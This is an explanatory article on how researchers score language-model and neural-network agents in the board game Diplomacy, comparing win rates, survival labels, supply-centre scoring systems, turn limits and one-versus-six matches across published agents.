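# Evaluating language-model agents in the board game Diplomacy: tournaments, win rates and survival measures

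## What does a score in Diplomacy have to sum up?

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Each player runs one country, bargains with the other six, and moves armies and fleets to take territory. Allan B. Calhamer designed the game in 1954 and published it in 1959. AI researchers have worked on it since the 1980s, and until recently they wrote their programs' rules of play by hand, as Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) recount in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Since 2019 they have also used the game to test neural networks that learn from past games and, more recently, general-purpose language models like those behind ChatGPT. In this work, an *agent* is a program that plays one of the countries.

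To compare agents, researchers reduce each game to a number, which may reflect whether the agent won, whether it survived to the end, or how much of the map it held. That number has to sum up a game that can last dozens of turns. Six other players shape the game's course, and some countries are easier to play than others. Most problems with Diplomacy scores come from the rules of the game.

### How a game runs

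The board divides Europe and its surroundings into 75 provinces, 34 of which are *supply centres*. Seven countries, or *powers*, compete for them: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Under the sixth edition of the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), each power starts with three supply centres and three units, except Russia, which starts with four of each. The remaining 12 centres have no owner at first. A unit is an army or a fleet. All units are equally strong, and a province can hold only one.

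Each turn covers half a year, spring or fall, beginning in 1901. Before they move, players talk in private or in public. They may say anything, and promises are not binding. Then each player secretly writes one order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, which adds one to that unit's strength. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water.

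Supply centres change owners only after a fall turn, when a power takes any centre its units occupy. It keeps the centre, even after the unit leaves, until another power's unit ends a fall turn there. Powers with more centres than units may then build new units, and powers with fewer must disband some. Each captured centre therefore supports another unit, which can help capture more centres. A power with no centres has no units and is out of the game.

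All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot push out another without help. In the rulebook's simplest example, a French army in Marseilles attacks a German army in Burgundy while a second French army, in Gascony, supports the attack. The table adds a possible English army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy.

| Orders | Attacking strength | Defending strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
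| The French army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy; the German army there holds | 1 | 1 | Nothing moves |
| As above, and the French army in Gascony supports the attack | 2 | 1 | France takes Burgundy; the German army must retreat or disband |
| As above, and the English army in Belgium supports the German army | 2 | 2 | Nothing moves |

Suppose the English player had promised Germany that support. Germany's order is the same either way, but it keeps Burgundy only if the English player keeps the promise. A fourth player could also cut the French support by attacking Gascony with an army from Spain, even if the attack fails. Burgundy is not a supply centre, so this exchange doesn't change the centre count straight away. But it borders four of them (Paris, Marseilles, Munich and Belgium), so the effect may well appear a year or two later.

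A power that controls 18 of the 34 centres after a fall turn wins outright, which is called a *solo win*. Otherwise the surviving players can agree to a draw. The 2023 edition of the rules adds a turn limit and a time limit, and the player with the most centres wins when either is reached. The previous edition, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), had only solo wins and draws, and all survivors shared a draw equally.

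This matters for evaluating agents because researchers often have to cut long games short. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treat a game that reaches its turn limit as a draw and divide the credit according to the centres each player holds. An agent that leads with 12 centres when the turns run out would win under the 2023 rulebook but draw under their convention, so a published "win rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which endings count as wins.

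Diplomacy players call their messages *press*. In *full-press* games players negotiate freely, including in private, and in *no-press* games they send no messages. They can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared games with and without messages in a collection of more than 150,000 games between people. About one support order in seven was for another power's unit, with or without private messages. But the attack or defence would have failed without that support only 7.7% of the time in no-press games, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages.

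### Where chance comes in

Diplomacy players draw their powers at random before the first turn. According to the rulebook, this is the only element of chance in the game, but it can affect the result considerably. In the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%. Austria was defeated in 48.1% of games and France in 25.7%.

An agent's *seat* is the power it plays in a given game, and the *line-up* is the set of agents that fill all seven seats. Seven different agents can be seated in 5,040 ways, and the seating matters because an agent's result depends partly on its neighbours. In games that Turkey won, nearby Austria survived to the end 9% of the time, and distant England 78%. An agent that starts next to the strongest player may be eliminated by the middle of the game, while an equally good agent in a far corner shares in a draw.

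The rest of the chance comes from the players. Suppose a defender has one spare unit and two threatened centres. The defender has to guess which centre the attacker will go for, and the attacker has to guess which one the defender will cover. A predictable player loses this guessing game, so the best way to play may have to be partly random, as Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. Many agents pick their orders by a weighted lottery, and language models usually pick their words the same way.

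A computer draws such lotteries with a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. In principle, the same agents in the same seats with the same seeds will play the same game again. This helps in checking a result, but repeated games add new evidence only if something varies between them. If seven agents never randomised and always kept the same seats, a thousand games between them would all be identical.

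Experimenters sometimes add chance to the game. In a tournament against people, Bakhtin and colleagues wanted games to last only a few hours, so they ended each game at random, with a 20% chance at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance from 1913 on. The players knew these odds. This is a reasonable way to stop players from timing a last-minute grab, though it gave some leaders more time than others to turn a lead into a win.

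With this much variation, an average over a limited number of games will differ from the agent's true average. The *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. For example, if an agent wins one game in seven in the long run, its win rate over 100 independent games will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points, so 11% and 18% are both unremarkable results. Gray and colleagues and Bakhtin and colleagues both print one standard error after the "±" sign, and the true average lies outside that range roughly a third of the time.

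### Seven players instead of two

Chess has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses. A program that beats another in most of their games is the better of the two at that match, since no third player affected the results. Balanced two-player games of this kind also have a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, and programs can in principle find it by playing against themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues use this to explain why self-play worked so well in chess and Go, and why it gives no such assurance once players have to cooperate. Anthony and colleagues list the number of players among the reasons Diplomacy is hard for learning methods.

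A Diplomacy score is hard to interpret because an agent's result always depends in part on the other six players. Two agents in the same game may sit at opposite ends of the map, never fight, and finish with 11 centres and 3 because one of them had a weak neighbour. They may also be allies who both do well at the expense of the rest. The same quality of play might have led to a different result with six other players.

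Strength can even count against a player. Paquette and colleagues say that the other players fairly often join forces against the leading power and force a draw. Gray and colleagues say that draws are common among experienced players for the same reason. They also describe cooperation as almost essential to winning, though only one player can win. So, unlike a chess engine, an agent with excellent tactics may do badly because nobody wants to work with it, or because the others notice its strength in time to stop it.

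A score also needs a reference value, and with seven players the natural one is 1/7, or 14.3%. If each game is worth one point, which goes to a solo winner or is shared among the players in a draw, the seven players must average 1/7 of a point. An agent that plays every seat equally often against six copies of itself should therefore score 14.3% in the long run. Gray and colleagues use this figure as the score for average play, both against people and against other programs.

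This reference value of one in seven applies to shares of a point. It is too high for solo wins, because average players would win one game in seven outright only if every game had a solo winner. In the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected, 39.9% ended in an outright win, so the average player won outright in fewer than 6% of games. A score of 14.3% is therefore ordinary, but an agent that won 14.3% of its games outright against those players would be winning about two and a half times as often as the average player.

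What counts as an ordinary score also depends on the opponents. Researchers usually fill some or all of the other seats with a *baseline agent*, a fixed and known agent used as a standard of comparison for new ones. Winning more than one game in seven is easy against a crude baseline but may be impressive against a good one.

### The agents

DumbBot, which David Norman wrote for a hobbyists' project, is the crudest program still regularly used as a baseline. Norman says in *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* that it has only 1,200 lines of code, and according to *David's Diplomacy AI Page*, it took two days to write. It assigns a value to each province, ranks its possible orders by those values and applies some rules to keep its units from getting in each other's way. Norman never tuned the numbers behind these values, and a comment in the source code, reproduced in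 *Optimizing a Diplomacy Bot Using Genetic Algorithms*, describes them as "just values that seemed right at the time".

The next four agents play no-press games and use neural networks. Paquette and colleagues built DipNet by training a network to predict the orders people gave in past games, then trained a second version further through self-play. Gray and colleagues built SearchBot, which starts from a similar imitation of human play and searches one turn ahead for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, which learned entirely from games against itself. Largely the same researchers built Diplodocus a year later. It also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. Its two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High,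 differ in the strength of that penalty.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that added conversation by combining a planning program with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on messages from human games. The planner computes what Cicero and its partner might both do, the language model generates a message to fit that plan, and filters remove nonsensical or unwise messages.

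Later agents rely more on language models. Richelieu (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) plays full-press games without human game data. It uses an existing language model to judge the other players' intentions, set goals, negotiate and choose orders, and it consults a memory of earlier games against itself when a similar position comes up. DipLLM (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) returns to no-press play. A unit has about 26 possible orders, so a power with ten units has more than a hundred trillion combinations to choose from. DipLLM therefore chooses for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. Xu and colleagues trained it on games that DipNet had played, giving more weight to the orders that a search had rated highly.

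The newest entrants are general-purpose language models with no Diplomacy training, which receive a description of the board in words and answer with messages and orders. The publisher Every put 18 such models into play in June 2025 with *AI Diplomacy*, where each power may send up to five messages in a negotiation phase. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a *harness* for these models, the software that shows a model the board, passes on its messages and submits its orders. The harness lists every legal move for the model to choose from. If the model takes longer than 30 seconds or returns an order that makes no sense, the harness prompts it again, and if that fails too, the unit holds. A low score for such a model can therefore come from trouble with the format as well as from poor strategy.

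## What do win rate, survival and supply-centre share each measure?

Researchers score a finished game of Diplomacy in two ways. They can label each player's result, for example as a win or a defeat, and count how often an agent gets each label. Or they can give each player points, usually based on the supply centres it holds at the end. But papers divide the points differently, and two papers may use the same label for different endings.

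To compare the measures, suppose a game stops without an outright winner and the seven powers hold 12, 8, 7, 4, 3, 0 and 0 centres.

### Labels

Tables of results often have four columns: *win*, *most SC* (short for supply centres), *survived* and *defeated*. Paquette et al. used them to compare DipNet with older programs, and Guan et al. and Xu et al. use them too. If nobody wins outright, the game counts as a draw, and the player with the most centres is recorded under *most SC*. The other players in a draw are recorded as *survived* if they still hold a centre and *defeated* otherwise. Each column gives the share of games that ended with that result.

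On the example board, one player leads with 12 centres, four others have survived and two are defeated. The players with 8 and 3 centres both count as survivors, though the one with 8 was a serious contender and the one with 3 was nearly eliminated.

Win rate is even cruder, since all seven players on this board count as not having won. An agent that reached 17 centres in every game but never 18 would have a win rate of zero, the same as an agent that always lost its last centre in 1903.

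*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), which tests how well language models predict changes on the board, counts a game as a success if the agent has at least as many centres after ten phases of play as it had at the start. A player that drops from 13 centres to 12 therefore fails, even though it holds more centres than a player that succeeds by staying on 3.

### Points for a draw

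Most points systems agree about outright wins: the winner takes everything, or nearly everything. They differ in how they divide a draw.

The simplest method is the *plain share*, a player's centres divided by 34. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, an online league for language-model players, scores games this way when they reach the turn limit without a winner. Paquette and colleagues used much the same rule when they trained DipNet through self-play. A solo winner earned 34 points, and players in a draw split the 34 points in proportion to their centres.

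An *equal split*, which players call draw-size scoring, ignores the centre count and gives each of *n* survivors 1/*n* of a point. The blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020) presents it as the natural system for anyone who wants to score by the rules of the game, which allow only a win, a draw or a loss.

The *sum-of-squares score* is the usual choice in research on trained agents. Gray and colleagues and Bakhtin and colleagues both use it, except in games against people on a website where the host picks the scoring system. For a player with C centres, it is

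C² ÷ (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²),

where C₁ to C₇ are the centre counts of all seven players. The squares on the example board are 144, 64, 49, 16, 9, 0 and 0, which add up to 282, so the leader scores 144/282, or 51.1%.

Guan and colleagues use a fourth method to compare several agents at once. It comes from C-Diplo, a family of scoring systems for human tournaments, and divides 99 points among the seven players, mainly by rank. In a draw, the player with the most centres gets 37 points, the second 14 and the third 7, and every player also gets one point per centre and one for taking part. If one player wins outright, that player gets 93 points and the other six get 1 each.

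| Centres | Plain share | Equal split | Sum of squares | Rank points (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35.3% | 20% | 51.1% | 50 |
| 8 | 23.5% | 20% | 22.7% | 23 |
| 7 | 20.6% | 20% | 17.4% | 15 |
| 4 | 11.8% | 20% | 5.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 8.8% | 20% | 3.2% | 4 |
| 0 (two players) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 each |

The leader gets 20% of a point under the equal split, 35% under the plain share and 51% under the sum of squares. The order is reversed for the player with three centres, who gets more than twice as much under the equal split as under the plain share, and about six times as much as under the sum of squares.

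Sum-of-squares scores and rank points look similar on this board but differ when the race is close. With 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres among four survivors, the sum of squares gives the top three 39%, 33% and 27%. Rank points give them 50, 26 and 18, so the leader gets nearly twice as much as a rival one centre behind. *Tournament Practices*, a guide to how human tournaments are run, puts C-Diplo at one extreme of the systems in use, where scores depend entirely on the ranking by centres and sharing in a draw makes no difference.

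Small variations within a scoring system are easy to miss. The version of C-Diplo in *Tournament Scoring* gives the leader 38 points instead of 37, which brings the total to 100. The World Diplomacy Database lists at least five systems with C-Diplo in their name.

A more serious difference is in how papers apply the sum-of-squares score. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the formula applies only if no player wins outright, since a solo winner takes the whole point. Xu and colleagues give the formula without this exception and seem to have applied it to won games as well. They report that DipLLM won 22.3% of its games and had the most centres in another 29.3%, which by their definition were draws. The leader of a draw always gets at least one-seventh of a point, so if each win counted as a full point, these games alone would bring DipLLM's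 average to at least 26.5%, but the published average is 23.0%.

Without the exception, a winner with 18 centres whose two remaining rivals hold 10 and 6 gets about 70% of a point. An agent that wins often would therefore score lower in such a table than in one that gives full credit for a win, for the same results.

### The Game Score

Duffy and colleagues use a different kind of formula for general-purpose language models. Their *Game Score* adds up three things: how long the model lasted, how many centres it held at the end, and a bonus for winning early. In symbols,

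Game Score = Y_alive + SC + (Y_max − Y_win),

where the last term applies only to a winner. Y_max is the last year the game may reach, Y_win is the year of the win, and SC is the number of centres. Y_alive is the year in which the model lost its last centre or the last permitted year, whichever comes first.

The benchmark games end in 1925. Adding a calendar year would give scores above 1,900, but Duffy and colleagues report averages between 29 and 41, so they evidently count 1901 as year 1 and 1925 as year 25. The formula then gives these results:

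| Ending | Years | Centres | Bonus | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1910 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 15 | 58 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Leads in 1925 with 12 centres | 25 | 12 | 0 | 37 |
| Still holds 3 centres in 1925 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 28 |
| Loses its last centre in 1904 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first row applies the formula exactly as written. A winner never loses its last centre, so it gets credit for all 25 years, even if the game stopped in 1910, and also gets the bonus. If the scoring program instead stops counting years at the win, the bonus only replaces the missing years, and every win with 18 centres would score 43, whenever it happens.

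On either reading, most of the score comes from staying in the game. If the example board is the position in 1925, the player with 3 centres scores 28, about three-quarters of the leader's 37. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the same player would get about 6% of the leader's score. A model that never attacks but defends well enough to keep three centres would get a respectable Game Score.

The Game Score fits poorly with what the models are told to do. The prompt used to get their orders sets a single objective: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." A model that follows this instruction should take large risks for a solo win, but its Game Score will be much lower whenever the risk leads to an early exit.

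The Game Score also has no equivalent of the one-in-seven reference value, because the players' scores don't add up to a fixed total as shares of a point do. If all seven players last until 1925, they average 29.9, because each gets 25 points for the years and they share 34 centres. Early exits lower that average, and on the literal reading early wins raise it.

### Who has survived?

Papers define "survived" and "defeated" differently, mainly in how they classify a player who still holds centres when another player wins outright.

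Suppose Germany wins with 18 centres while England has 9 and Turkey 7. Guan and colleagues record England and Turkey as defeated, along with the four players with no centres. Xu and colleagues count a player as defeated only if it has no centres at the end, so they record England and Turkey as having survived.

Both rules have a rationale. The object of the game is to win or to stop others from winning, and England failed at both. But England kept nine centres against six opponents, which takes some skill, and it did better than the four players who lost all their centres.

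Human tournaments also differ on this. Under the *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, players who are still alive when someone else wins outright score as if they had been eliminated that year. NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the rules for the 2025 world championship, gives these survivors four points per centre and eliminated players one point for each year they played. Oddly, a player eliminated in 1907 therefore earns seven points, more than the four earned by a player who survives someone else's win with a single centre.

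Switching from one rule to the other would change the label of about 15% of the players in the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected. About 40% of those games had an outright winner, and the survival figures imply that between two and three of the six losers in such a game still held centres at the end.

It matters at least as much in the matches between Richelieu and Cicero. When Richelieu played four of the powers and Cicero three, the win rates of the seven players added up to 45.4%, so about 45 games in every 100 had an outright winner. Under Guan and colleagues' rule, each of those games produced six defeats, which makes about 272 defeats per 100 games played. The table shows about 314 in all, so nearly nine in ten defeats came in games that another player won. The table doesn't show how many of those defeated players still had centres, so Richelieu's 44.6% "defeated" rate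 is a poor measure of how often it lost all its territory.

The papers also differ on whether the player with the most centres in a draw counts as a survivor. Guan and colleagues' four columns add up to 100%, so their survivors don't include this player. Xu and colleagues' win, survived and defeated columns add up to 100% without the "most SC" column, so their survivors must include this player. On the example board, Guan and colleagues would count four survivors and Xu and colleagues five.

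Because of these two differences, Richelieu's survival rate of about 40% cannot be compared with DipLLM's 50.3%. Adding Richelieu's "most SC" rate to its survival rate would remove one difference. Removing the other would require the final centre counts from the games that somebody won, which the averages don't include.

Neither paper counts an agent's own wins as survival, so a low survival rate can mean that the agent wins often. When one copy of DipNet played six opponents that chose their orders at random, it won all 1,000 games, so its survival rate was 0%. The share of games in which an agent is not defeated is easier to interpret, provided the paper defines defeat.

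### Risk, caution and stopping a leader

How an agent ought to play depends on the measure, which matters most if researchers train the agent on that measure or tell it how they will score the game. On the example board, the leader can accept the draw with 12 centres or take a gamble that either wins the game outright or leaves it with no centres. The chance of success needed for the gamble to break even differs between measures. The table gives that chance for the leader, and for the player with three centres if it had the same choice.

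| Measure | Leader with 12 centres | Player with 3 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |
| Equal split | 20% | 20% |
| Plain share | 35% | 9% |
| Sum of squares | 51% | 3% |
| Rank points | 53% | 3% |
| Game Score, if the gamble comes in 1912 | 57% | 36% |

Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of winning. It should gamble if the measure is win rate, equal split or plain share, and take the draw under the other three. An agent that gambles may look reckless in a table of sum-of-squares scores, even though it is playing correctly for a win. Both players should be most cautious under the Game Score, because a player eliminated in 1912 loses 13 years' worth of points as well as its centres.

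The 2025 world championship rewards a solo win much more heavily. Under NADF's rules, a leader with 12 centres in a five-way draw gets 156 points: 120 for the centres, a bonus of 24 for having the most, and 12 as its share of points split among the survivors. A solo win earns 400. If a failed attempt at a solo win would end the leader's game in 1912, the leader needs about a 37% chance of success to break even, compared with 51% under sum-of-squares scoring.

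Measures also differ in whom they encourage a player to attack. Suppose the player with 8 centres can take one more. Under plain share, the extra centre is worth 2.9 percentage points whoever loses it. Under the sum of squares, it is worth 6.7 points if taken from the leader but 4.9 if taken from the player with three centres, because weakening the leader also shrinks the total of the squares. This player therefore has a reason to attack the leader. *Tournament Scoring* criticises the sum of squares for exaggerating small gaps between players, but grants that it makes dull games less likely.

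Under an equal split, the extra centre is worth nothing unless taking it eliminates a player. If the player with three centres is eliminated, the remaining four get 25% each instead of 20%. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* points out that players can increase their share of a draw by eliminating those they don't need. So the leader and the second-placed player may do best to attack the weakest player together. The weakest player's best defence is to make itself necessary, for example by holding a province that blocks another player's advance.

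Most of these systems give players a strong reason to prevent a rival's solo win, because such a win reduces their own score to zero or close to zero. The Game Score and Xu and colleagues' survival rate are exceptions. Under the literal Game Score formula, a model with five centres when a rival wins in 1915 gets 30 points, the same as if it had held them until 1925. It loses no points by letting the rival win, as long as the rival takes the last few centres it needs from other players.

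A measure can let one player gain without another losing. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which presents a variant of the game for studying cooperation, considers a score based on the square root of a player's centre count after a fixed number of turns. It concludes that players might take the unowned centres and then leave their units in place until near the end.

### What a limit on game years does

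A game of Diplomacy between cautious players can go on for a very long time, so organisers of human tournaments often set the final game year in advance. Most tournament games then end in a draw because there is rarely time for anyone to win outright, according to *How to Play Diplomacy Part 3* (2018). Researchers' turn limits can have the same effect.

A limit on game length turns some wins into draws. If an agent usually has 14 centres by 1908 and reaches the winning total of 18 in 1911, its win rate will be high when games can run until 1925 and near zero when they stop in 1908, even though it plays the same way. A short limit favours agents that expand quickly over agents that build up a strong position first. Win rates are comparable only if the games had the same limit, or limits so late that few games reached them.

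The penalty for missing the win depends on the measure. Suppose the agent has 17 centres when the game stops, and its two surviving rivals have 9 and 8. Under sum-of-squares scoring, it gets 67% of a point instead of 100%. An equal split gives it 33%, and its win rate for the game is zero. Its Game Score is only one point lower, since 17 centres in 1925 score 42 and a win in that year scores 43.

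Ending games earlier also raises survival rates, because there is less time to eliminate players and more of them still hold a centre or two at the end. Under Guan and colleagues' definition, survival rates rise further because each win that becomes a draw turns up to six defeats into survivals. An agent can therefore seem to have become better at surviving when the only change is that games end earlier.

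Players also play differently towards the end if they know when the game will end. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so it is the best time to attack an ally. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* gives a first-hand account of a player colluding with another to take five or six centres on the last move. Softmax addresses the opposite problem, in which an agent hands its centres to a partner at the end. Under a plain share, the giver loses exactly as much as the partner gains with each centre, although this would not deter someone who entered both agents.

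One remedy is to hide when the game will end. NADF's rules for the world championship set a finishing time for the final round between 1:30 and 3:30 pm, which only the tournament directors know. Bakhtin and colleagues' random endings also keep players from knowing when the game will end. Duffy and colleagues, by contrast, tell each model every turn which year will be the last. A late betrayal in their games may be a sensible response to the deadline, and the model might have kept its word in a longer game. They list the 1925 limit as a limitation and suggest that a later one might separate the models better.

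### When agents change places

Two agents can easily swap ranks when the measure changes. For example, suppose one agent wins outright by 1910 in one game out of four and loses its last centre in 1905 in the other three. Another agent never wins but always finishes second on the example board, with 8 centres.

The first agent is ahead on win rate (25% to 0%), equal split (25% to 20%), plain share (25% to 23.5%), sum of squares (25% to 22.7%) and rank points (24 to 23). The second agent survives every game and has a higher average Game Score (33 to 18). If the first agent won 22% of its games instead of 25%, it would also fall behind on plain share, sum of squares and rank points.

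Published results contain milder cases of these measures ranking agents differently. Xu and colleagues tested DORA, which learned without human games, alongside DNVI, a related agent that began by imitating people. DORA won slightly more often (4.7% vs. 4.3%), but DNVI had the better sum-of-squares score (6.6% vs. 5.7%) and survived more often (35.8% vs. 33.0%). Both agents won so rarely against these opponents that the difference in win rate hardly matters.

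Whether Richelieu or Cicero has the higher survival rate depends on what counts as survival. In the matches with four Richelieu players and three Cicero players, Cicero's rate was higher, at 41.9% to Richelieu's 40.0%. If the leaders of draws also count as survivors, as they do for Xu and colleagues, Cicero's lead narrows, with 48.8% to 48.6%. If an agent's own wins count too, Richelieu is ahead, with 55.4% to 54.8%.

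## What does it show when one agent plays six copies of another?

An agent's rank can also depend on who plays the other six powers. In the simplest line-up, a *one-versus-six match*, the agent under test plays one power and copies of a second agent play the rest. Each copy plays for its own score, so the copies aren't officially a team.

### Running and reading a match

To compare agents A and B, an experimenter plays a series of games with one copy of A and six copies of B, changing which power A plays from game to game, and records A's average score. The experimenter then swaps the agents and records the average score of one B against six As. For A, this second match is *six-versus-one*.

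If each game is worth one point and A averages *a*, the six copies of B share the remaining 1 − *a*, an average of (1 − *a*)/6 each. A therefore averages above 1/7, or 14.3%, exactly when it outscores the average copy of B in the same games.

Gray and colleagues found that one SearchBot playing against six DipNets averaged 51.1% under sum-of-squares scoring. The DipNets averaged about 8.2% each, so SearchBot scored roughly six times as much as a typical opponent. When one DipNet played against six SearchBots, it averaged 0.7%, and each SearchBot averaged about 16.6%.

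SearchBot did very well in both matches, though 16.6% looks poor next to 51.1%. Six copies can never average more than 16.7% each, even if the lone agent always scores zero. For this reason, papers usually give the lone agent's score in both directions. The two scores can combine in three ways:

| A among six Bs | B among six As | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14.3% | Below 14.3% | A has the advantage in both line-ups |
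| Below 14.3% | Below 14.3% | A newcomer does badly in either group |
| Above 14.3% | Above 14.3% | A newcomer does well in either group |

Most published pairs, including SearchBot and DipNet, are of the first kind. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* uses an idea from evolutionary game theory to interpret the score as a measure of whether a single newcomer could "invade" a population of the other agent. In the second row, neither agent can invade the other's population, so it makes little sense to ask which is stronger.

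### DipNet and its opponents

Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet against five opponents, playing one DipNet against six copies of each opponent and one copy of each opponent against six DipNets. The simplest opponent picks a random legal order for each unit. GreedyBot takes neighbouring supply centres but cannot support an attack. DumbBot, the hobbyists' program, can coordinate its units. Albert estimates how likely its orders are to succeed and forms alliances without sending messages. Its author, Jason van Hal, calls it the best Diplomacy AI he knows of. The fifth opponent is the version of DipNet that trained further through self-play.

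Most matches had 1,000 games in each direction. Those with DumbBot had 950, and those with Albert had only 208 and 278. The table gives the share of games with each result.

| Opponent | Lone DipNet: win | Most SC | Survived | Defeated | Lone opponent: win | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.6% |
| GreedyBot | 97.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
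| DumbBot | 74.8% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Albert | 28.9% | 5.3% | 42.8% | 23.1% | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| Self-play DipNet | 6.2% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 52.1% | 14.0% | 39.6% |

DipNet clearly outperforms the four hand-written programs, whichever side has the six copies. But the ranking of those programs changes with the setup. Six DumbBots were much harder for DipNet to beat than six GreedyBots, yet a lone DumbBot was defeated slightly more often than a lone GreedyBot.

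In the last row, the self-play version won 14.0% of its games against six ordinary DipNets, while an ordinary DipNet won 6.2% in the reverse match. Two other teams later replayed this pairing with different scoring. Gray and colleagues got 18.9% and 6.7% under sum-of-squares scoring. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* reports 15.1% and 8.3%, with credit split equally among survivors when a game is unfinished after about 80 game years. The self-play version did better in all three comparisons, but the gap between its score and the reference value varied.

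### SearchBot and the agent that beat its baselines

One-versus-six matches isolate the effect of a single change well because the six opponents stay the same. Gray and colleagues first improved DipNet's imitation of human play and called the resulting network the Blueprint. One Blueprint among six DipNets scored 20.2%. SearchBot, which adds the one-turn search to the Blueprint, scored 51.1% against the same opponents, so most of the gain came from the search.

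They also built BRBot, which considers the same candidate orders as SearchBot but assumes the other six players will behave exactly like the Blueprint. It picks the orders that do best against that behaviour. SearchBot instead looks for an equilibrium, in which the other players may also be choosing good replies.

| Lone agent | Six DipNets | Six self-play DipNets | Six Blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
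| BRBot | 67.3% | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 35.2% | 52.7% |

BRBot wins all three comparisons by a wide margin. But when the two agents played each other, BRBot scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots. Ranking the agents by their results against these baselines would therefore give the wrong order, at least for games between the two.

A high score against six fixed copies can therefore come from knowing the opponent well. Gray and colleagues trained an agent solely to beat six copies of the Blueprint, and it scored at least 54%. SearchBot itself was too slow to train against, but a similar agent scored at least 42% against a fast imitation of it. These scores measure how *exploitable* the six copies are, meaning how much an opponent can gain by adapting to them. They don't show that the trained agent would do well against other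 opponents.

Some researchers now train language models in the same format. In *Diplomacy RL*, for instance, GoodStartLabs trained a version of Qwen3-235B to play France against six copies of another model, Grok-4-fast.

### Why six copies can be hard to join

Cooperation in Diplomacy often requires two players to make matching choices. Suppose France has an army in Marseilles, England has one in Belgium, and both want to drive a lone German army out of Burgundy. One has to attack while the other supports, and in a no-press game they cannot discuss who does which.

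| | England supports a French attack | England attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | France takes Burgundy | Nothing moves |
| **France supports an English attack** | Nothing moves | England takes Burgundy |

Both successful combinations are stable, since neither player gains by changing its order alone. A group in which everyone expects France to attack in this position does well, and a second group in which everyone expects England to attack does equally well. But if a French player from the second group joins the first, France and England will each support an attack that the other doesn't make. The German army then stays where it is, even though both players followed a sensible habit.

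A game contains many such choices, including whom to attack first and which units to leave undefended next to a friendly neighbour. Six copies of one agent share the same habits, so they can cooperate without exchanging messages. The newcomer has to guess those habits from the orders it sees. It may look hostile when it means to help, or leave itself open to attack by a player it mistook for an ally.

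Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to language in their later paper on Diplodocus. Agents that invent a language from scratch will almost certainly not arrive at English, however well they understand one another. More training with each other would not help them talk to an English speaker.

Copies of an agent don't automatically coordinate. SearchBot's search is partly random, so seven SearchBots could in principle each compute a different equilibrium and play incompatible strategies. Gray and colleagues checked for this by averaging the results of independent searches. The averages were about as close to an equilibrium as the individual results, which suggests the searches agreed well enough.

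Training through self-play can also change how an agent cooperates. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games among copies of each DipNet version. The version trained through self-play gave 9.1% of its support orders to other powers' units, compared with 7.4% for the original, but that support changed the outcome only 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the original.

### DORA and incompatible conventions

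The clearest evidence that habits matter comes from DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained without any human games. They trained a second agent, HumanDNVI-NPU, by a similar method but started it from networks that had learned from human play. In its training games, it considered only orders that the original human-imitating network proposed. The table lists HumanDNVI-NPU as the human-started agent and gives the lone agent's sum-of-squares score.

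| Lone agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA looks mediocre as the lone agent. It beats DipNet by much less than SearchBot does, and it scores somewhat below 14.3% against six SearchBots. But six copies of DORA are extremely hard to play against, and no lone opponent averages more than 3.2%.

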